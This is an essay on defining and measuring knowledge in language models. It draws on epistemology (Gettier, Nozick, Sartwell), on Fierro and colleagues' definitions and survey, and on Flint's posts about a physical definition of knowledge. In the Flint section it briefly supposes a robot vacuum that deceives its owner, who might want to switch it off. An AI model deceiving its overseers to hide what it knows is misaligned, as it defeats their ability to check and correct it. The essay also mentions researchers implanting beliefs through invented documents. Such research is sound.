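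When Artificial Analysis combines this test with others into an overall score, its Intelligence Index, it replaces the test's own index with two separate measures. Accuracy counts for 10 points out of 100, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5. A model can therefore lose points by answering more questions correctly. For example, a model that gets 79% of the questions right and 12% wrong, and declines 9%, earns 7.9 points for accuracy and 5 × (1 − 12/21), or 2.14, for avoiding hallucination, a total of 10.04. If it then learns some of the answers it lacked, and gets 80% right and 12% wrong, it earns 8.0 and 5 × (1 − 12/20), or 2.0, a total of 10.0. Its score falls although it knows more and makes no new mistakes, because the same wrong answers are now a larger share of the questions it fails to get right. The test's own index would have risen by one point.

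## Whether true belief is enough for knowledge

K gives a machine credit for every belief that is in the truth set, however the machine came to hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the usual objection with a coin toss. William believes, for no particular reason, that the coin will land tails, and it does. His belief was true, but he didn't know how the coin would land. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes several philosophers who deny that a lucky guess is knowledge, one of whom calls the general point uncontroversial.

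Most philosophers say that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it also has a proper basis, which they call justification. On one view, a belief is justified if it fits the believer's evidence. Reliabilists say instead that the process behind the belief must usually produce true beliefs. Their view is easier to apply to a machine, because an examiner can measure how often the machine is right, but the result depends on how the examiner describes the process, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. Suppose a model gets 90% of all factual questions right but only 20% of questions about birthdays. When it gets a birthday right, the process behind the answer is reliable if described as "answering factual questions" but unreliable if described as "answering questions about birthdays".

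"Know" may also have a weaker everyday sense that requires only true belief. In John Hawthorne's example, someone asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. We might answer by counting the students who say "Vienna", without asking how they learned it. K measures knowledge in this sense quite well, but most philosophers who accept the weaker sense think there is a stronger one too.

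K can also leave out knowledge. In a case from Colin Radford, Albert thinks he knows no English history and regards his quiz answers as guesses, but he gets most of them right, including the year Elizabeth I died (1603). Radford concludes that Albert knows the date without believing it. Others reply that he believes it without realising, or that he doesn't know it. A language model that reports low confidence in mostly correct answers is in a similar position, and a confidence threshold would leave those facts out of B.

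### Gettier's cases

In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that even justified true belief is not always knowledge, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* reports that almost all epistemologists agree. In Gettier's two cases, someone infers a truth from a falsehood that they have good reason to believe. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a similar case in the eighth century, in which a thirsty traveller mistakes a mirage for water and then finds real water under a rock at the same spot.

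Machine P, from the earlier example about a chemist's dates, could easily be in this position. It believes that the chemist lived from 1850 to 1920. Suppose it infers from this that the chemist died at 70. The real dates are 1840 and 1910, so the age is right. If the wrong dates came from a normally reliable encyclopedia, machine P's belief about the age is justified, but true only by coincidence. Machine P still earns a point on K for this belief.

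One repair is to require that the belief not rest on an inference from anything false. This deals with machine P, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases that involve no such inference. In one, Henry is driving through a county full of barn facades that look real from the road, and he happens to look at the only real barn. He correctly believes he is seeing a barn, but it seems wrong to say that he knows it. A language model would be in much the same position if it learned a true claim from the one accurate article on a website full of convincing fabrications.

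### Tracking the truth

Robert Nozick proposed a different condition in 1981, called sensitivity:

if p were false, the person would not believe p.

William fails this test because he would have believed the coin would land tails even if it had been about to land heads. Henry also fails if a facade would have stood in the barn's place had the barn not been there. Nozick also required that the person still believe p in slightly different circumstances where p is true. Rewording a question checks something like this second condition.

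If we apply only the sensitivity condition, the measure becomes

tracked overlap = the number of propositions p in B ∩ T such that, if p were false, the machine would not believe p

This can't be larger than K. For a language model's belief to be sensitive, the training text has to depend on the facts, and the belief has to depend on the text. Both probably hold for the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If another city were the capital, web pages would name that city, and a model trained on them would have learned that instead.

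Sensitivity is a poor test of mathematical knowledge. It is impossible for 97 not to be prime, and on the standard account every "if" statement about an impossible situation is true, so even a lucky guess that 97 is prime passes. Saul Kripke raised another problem. Suppose that Henry's barn is red and that nobody can paint the facades red. His belief that he sees a red barn is sensitive, because a facade would not have looked red. His belief that he sees a barn is not, because a facade of another colour would have fooled him. By this test, he knows that there is a red barn but not that there is a barn. An examiner who used tracked overlap might similarly give a machine a point for a detailed claim but not for a simpler claim that follows from it.

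### Sartwell's reply

Crispin Sartwell argued in the early 1990s that knowledge is simply true belief, which would make these corrections unnecessary. In Sartwell's view, lucky guesses aren't counterexamples because a guess isn't a belief. A belief has to belong to a system of related beliefs, which is the idea behind belief⁺.

*'Knowledge is True Belief' Rebutted* (Aikin, 2010) sets out two of Sartwell's arguments that true belief is enough for knowledge. The first rests on examples. Someone struggling with a mathematical problem suddenly sees the solution but not the proof. A parent correctly believes, despite mounting evidence to the contrary, that a son accused of murder is innocent. Sartwell thinks both people know. The second argument is a dilemma. If we want justification only because it helps us reach true beliefs, it is a way of checking for knowledge and not part of what knowledge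 is. If we want it for its own sake, knowledge has two goals that can conflict, which Sartwell thinks makes the concept incoherent.

Aikin replies that the mathematician has training, and that unconscious reasoning may have justified the answer. A toddler who dreamed up the same solution wouldn't know it. Two goals can conflict without making a concept incoherent, which seems enough to answer the second half of the dilemma. A good sport, for example, has to play well and play fair, although cheating may sometimes help someone play better. Le Morvan (2002), in *Is mere true belief knowledge?*, also concludes that Sartwell's case fails.

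Aikin tests the position with Carl, who loves the number three and bets his house on it in a game of keno. Carl is certain that three will win, and it does. He isn't guessing, at least not in the sense of lacking a belief, but he is still lucky, so excluding guesses doesn't exclude luck. Aikin suggests that the casino might let Carl say he "knew", because correcting him would be awkward and only the result affects the payout, though Carl's wife would presumably be less willing to let him say it.

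A language model could be luckier than Carl and have a more coherent set of beliefs. Suppose researchers implanted a made-up claim using invented documents, as Slocum and colleagues did, and the claim turned out to be true. The model could then have a firm, well-connected true belief, which Sartwell would presumably count as knowledge. But the documents would have been the same if the claim had been false. A user who learned where the belief came from would have no reason to trust the model's other answers from the same source.

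Aikin also argues that Sartwell's position rules out modesty. If I am aware that I believe something, I take it to be true, so on this view I should think I know it, and the same goes for all my other beliefs. This objection is weaker, because the author in the preface paradox could think she knows each claim in her book and still expect to be wrong about a few. Similarly, a machine that is 80% confident of a claim could be 80% confident that it knows the claim.

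### Five definitions for language models

Fierro and colleagues adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. Each would change the formula in a different way.

| Definition, and the philosopher they cite | A model knows p if | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | p is true and the model believes⁺ it | K falls to almost certainly zero |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | p is true, the model believes it, and there is a justification for it | K loses truths with no identifiable source or sound reasoning behind them |
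| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | The bank's contents replace B ∩ T |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | p is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | K loses truths that the model reached by luck or for another purpose |
| Successful prediction (Austin) | the model probably believes both p and its relevant consequences, and these are true | K loses isolated truths |

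Some of these definitions only loosely fit the philosophers they are paired with. Nozick is better known for tracking than for justified true belief. Timothy Williamson holds that only truths can be known, but the third definition doesn't mention truth. If the knowledge bank is whatever the model outputs, false statements count as knowledge too. A separate store of knowledge inside the network would be more interesting, but Fierro and colleagues knew of nobody who had found one. The word "only" also makes the fourth definition very demanding. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that a model trained to predict text might track the truth in order to predict well. Its beliefs would then not meet the definition.

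Justification is easier to look for. Researchers can try to trace an answer to a training document that states it, or check the reasoning the model gives. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) supports the first approach by matching standard test questions to FineWeb-Edu, a fully open collection of training text. This shows whether the answer was in the text a model was trained on, but not whether the model's answer came from there.

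Fierro and colleagues tested several of the definitions on one fact, that platypuses are mammals. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, instructed it to be truthful, and always took its most likely next token. They asked whether platypuses are mammals, then asked related questions whose answers should be consistent with the first. The model replied that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs. But it also replied that mammals don't lay eggs, which would mean that platypuses aren't mammals.

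Whether a true belief counts as knowledge can depend on the definition. Llama-3 fails the true-belief test because it also believes that mammals don't lay eggs, which contradicts the fact. It passes the justification test because it gave a sound explanation when asked to go step by step. Fierro and colleagues also pass it on successful prediction, since "mammals don't lay eggs" is right for nearly all mammals. Failing it on true belief seems harsh, because people say that birds fly without forgetting about penguins, and the model's step-by-step answer explained that a few unusual mammals lay eggs. Passing it on justification may be too generous, because a model can produce a good explanation afterward without having used it to reach its answer. This example covers only one fact and one model, so it can't show how often such conflicts occur.

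### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and 36% computer scientists. Respondents imagined that a scientist had established that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated statements of the five definitions from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). The table counts 1 and 2 as disagreement and 4 and 5 as agreement.

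| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Successful prediction | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The first row is most relevant to K. For brevity, the survey left out the requirement to believe every logical consequence, so respondents were judging something close to plain true belief. About half of the computer scientists accepted it, and about half of the philosophers rejected it.

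The groups also disagreed about existing models. Among philosophers, 11% said that language models have knowledge now and 54% said that they don't. Among computer scientists, the figures were 34% and 31%. More people thought that models could have knowledge in theory: 24% of philosophers said yes and 33% said no, compared with 55% and 21% of computer scientists. Only 22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists said that non-human entities can't know anything, though the question could have made them think of animals.

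These percentages come from only about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, so even with random sampling the margin of error would be up to 13 points for the first group and 16 for the second. The respondents were volunteers, recruited mostly through mailing lists. The survey is decent evidence that the two professions differ about current models, but it doesn't show whether computer scientists prefer justification or true belief. It dates from 2024, and opinions about "current" models may have changed as the models improved.

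### Instrumental knowledge

The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul credit models with a separate kind of knowledge, rather than saying simply that models know or don't know. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their account. A model has "instrumental knowledge" if it has learned statistical connections that let it make useful predictions, even if it lacks the grounded, conceptual understanding that people have. In this sense, a model could know that platypuses lay eggs without understanding what an egg is.

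On this account, K could serve as a rough count of instrumental knowledge, but the account doesn't obviously exclude guesses. If most of the actors in a test are French, a model that answers "French" every time is using a useful statistical connection. It has learned something about the group, but K counts this as knowing a separate fact about each actor.

Mariel Goddu and colleagues deny that language models have even this limited kind of knowledge. They argue that the models have no genuine beliefs and "don't know anything" in the human sense, and that speaking as if they did is dangerous because it misleads people about what the technology can do. If they are right, B is empty and every language model has a K of zero. The warning is reasonable, since people may well expect a machine that "knows" medicine to understand a patient. But we would still need a way to describe the difference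 between a model that gets 80% of medical questions right and one that gets 20%.

### Flint's search for a physical definition

All of these accounts start from something the machine believes or says. In *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Flint asks whether we could recognise knowledge from physics alone. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner that has unexpectedly learned a lot about human psychology. Its owner might want to switch it off, but questioning it wouldn't reliably reveal what it knew if it was trying to deceive people. If knowledge were some kind of match between the inside of a machine and its surroundings, the owner could look for that match directly. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), Flint previews four definitions of this kind and a counterexample to each.

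Resemblance is the simplest measure of knowledge, but it fails when information is stored in a form that doesn't look like its subject. By this measure, a sheet of paper gains knowledge of a coast as someone draws a map on it, because it looks more and more like the coast. A computer can store the same map as zeros and ones that look nothing like the coast.

Mutual information solves this problem, because it ignores how a thing stores information. It measures how many bits the state of one thing reveals about the state of another:

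I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Here H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a state. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, and a computer with a camera records the right box number. The object's location takes 3 bits to specify, and so does the record. Because either one determines the other, the two together take only 3 bits, so the mutual information is 3 + 3 − 3, or 3 bits. If the computer recorded a random box number, the two together would take 6 bits and the mutual information would be zero.

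Almost everything has mutual information with its surroundings, however. Light bouncing off the Earth leaves microscopic traces on a rock in orbit, so the rock has an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs. Flint therefore tries counting only information in a "digital abstraction layer", such as the zeros and ones in a computer's memory. In such a layer, we can predict the next pattern of zeros and ones without knowing what each electron is doing. This excludes the traces on the rock, but by this measure a video recorder has more knowledge than a person who has forgotten the details of what she saw but learned from it how things work. Turning recordings into a theory can't add mutual information with the surroundings, because it involves no new observations, even though this step seems to produce the most knowledge.

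The remaining definition is based on action. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021), a computer-driven go-kart is planning for a right turn when someone swaps it for a left turn at the last moment. Suppose the kart takes 8 seconds to get round, but would have taken 5 if the turn had been a left all along. The 3-second delay is a sign that it had built up knowledge of the right turn. A simpler kart that drives straight until it hits a wall takes 10 seconds either way, so it shows no such knowledge, even if it records everything on a hard drive.

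This is close to Nozick's idea, because it depends on what would happen if the facts were different. But here the kart reveals its knowledge by getting the changed turn wrong, since it hasn't had time to learn about the change. A kart that could replan instantly would lose no time and so appear to know nothing. In Flint's own counterexample, a ship's crew draw an accurate map of a coast, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depends on it, yet it seems odd to deny that the map contained knowledge.

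One commenter, duck_master, accepted that the rock contains knowledge and proposed that a thing has *actionable* knowledge of a fact if it represents the fact simply enough for someone to act on it. Flint replied that simplicity isn't enough, because marks on a piece of wood that record the moon's path are simpler than a textbook on Newtonian mechanics but much less useful. Another commenter, Chris_Leong, doubted that knowledge has a good definition independent of a goal, because the importance of a fact depends on what someone wants to do, and a storage device contains knowledge only relative to some way of reading it. Flint agreed that knowledge is relative to a goal but asked whether there is really no objective difference between an ordinary rock and an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts about the universe for anyone to decode.

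In reply to the ship case, Charlie Steiner suggested that we credit the map with knowledge because we expect people to be able to read maps, so a definition has to consider who might read it. The commenter johnswentworth described a lack of information as a limit on choice. A medieval smith who can't tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them alike, and a note that distinguishes them removes that limit. On this view, the ship's map would count as knowledge because of what it would have let a reader do, whether or not anyone read it.

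The overlap measure gives the orbiting rock a score of zero because the rock has no beliefs. But this assumes that we can tell which physical states are beliefs, and Flint was looking for a definition that didn't assume this.

### Removing the guesses

A full test of tracking would change the facts and check whether the machine's beliefs changed with them. Examiners can't change a fact such as the capital of Australia, but they can change the question. Fierro and colleagues describe a filter by Eden Biran and colleagues that discards a fact if the model can still predict it after a critical part of the question is removed.

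Suppose machine C gets its usual 60 questions right, and the examiner asks those 60 again with the subject removed. "What was Jean Marais's native language?" becomes "What was this actor's native language?" If the machine still answers 12 of them correctly, it didn't need to know who those 12 were about. Subtracting them leaves an overlap of 60 − 12 = 48.

This probably subtracts too much. A machine may know that Marais spoke French and also happen to say "French" about an unnamed actor. On the other 88 questions, the machine got 48 right, or 55%. If it knew the answers to the 12 at the same rate, it would know six or seven of them, and the corrected overlap would be about 55. The KaRR score corrects more gradually for the same kind of guess.

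Anyone who follows Sartwell and treats the 12 answers as guesses should also remove them from B and test the machine's ten wrong answers in the same way. If four of those also stay the same without the subject, B shrinks from 70 beliefs to 54 and the overlap falls, but belief accuracy rises from 86% to 89%.

*Verified Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2026) shows how easily a researcher can miss this problem. The project tried to read facts, such as a person's language, out of a model and accepted them only if a knowledge graph independently confirmed them. For some relations, the right answer was among the method's top ten, out of 16,648 candidates, up to 89.6% of the time. A baseline without the method scored zero. When the researchers gave the method 12 invented subjects, it confidently proposed 72 answers, and the graph confirmed none of them. But guessing "French" for every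 subject also passed the check, because the check tested whether an answer was true, not whether the model knew anything about the person.

Removing the subject doesn't catch guesses based on a clue in the name. A model that says Marais spoke French because the name looks French will fail without the name, so its answer counts among the 48. To catch such guesses, the examiner can ask about people whose names are misleading, such as the novelist John le Carré, a native English speaker who used a pen name. A model that gives the wrong answer for many less famous people with French-looking names is probably relying on the names. Whether its right answers are knowledge depends on the definition. A name is decent evidence of someone's language, so a reliabilist might accept them. Nozick wouldn't, because Marais's name could have been the same if he had grown up speaking English.

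Asking related questions reveals other kinds of luck. Machine P got the chemist's age right, but it would fail if the examiner asked for the dates. A pure guesser has a one in 64 chance of getting three related four-option questions right. This test doesn't help with a belief that was implanted by invented documents and happens to be true, because the model may have learned supporting claims along with it.

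Researchers who control the training text can directly test one link in tracking, whether a model's belief depends on that text. They could train two copies of a model on two sets of invented biographies, like Allen-Zhu and Li's, that differ only in where one person studied. If each copy gives the university in its own training text, the belief depends on the text. But a model would also pass this test if it had learned an invention that happened to be true. To rule that out, the examiner would have to find out how the text came to be written, for instance whether its author had checked the university's records.
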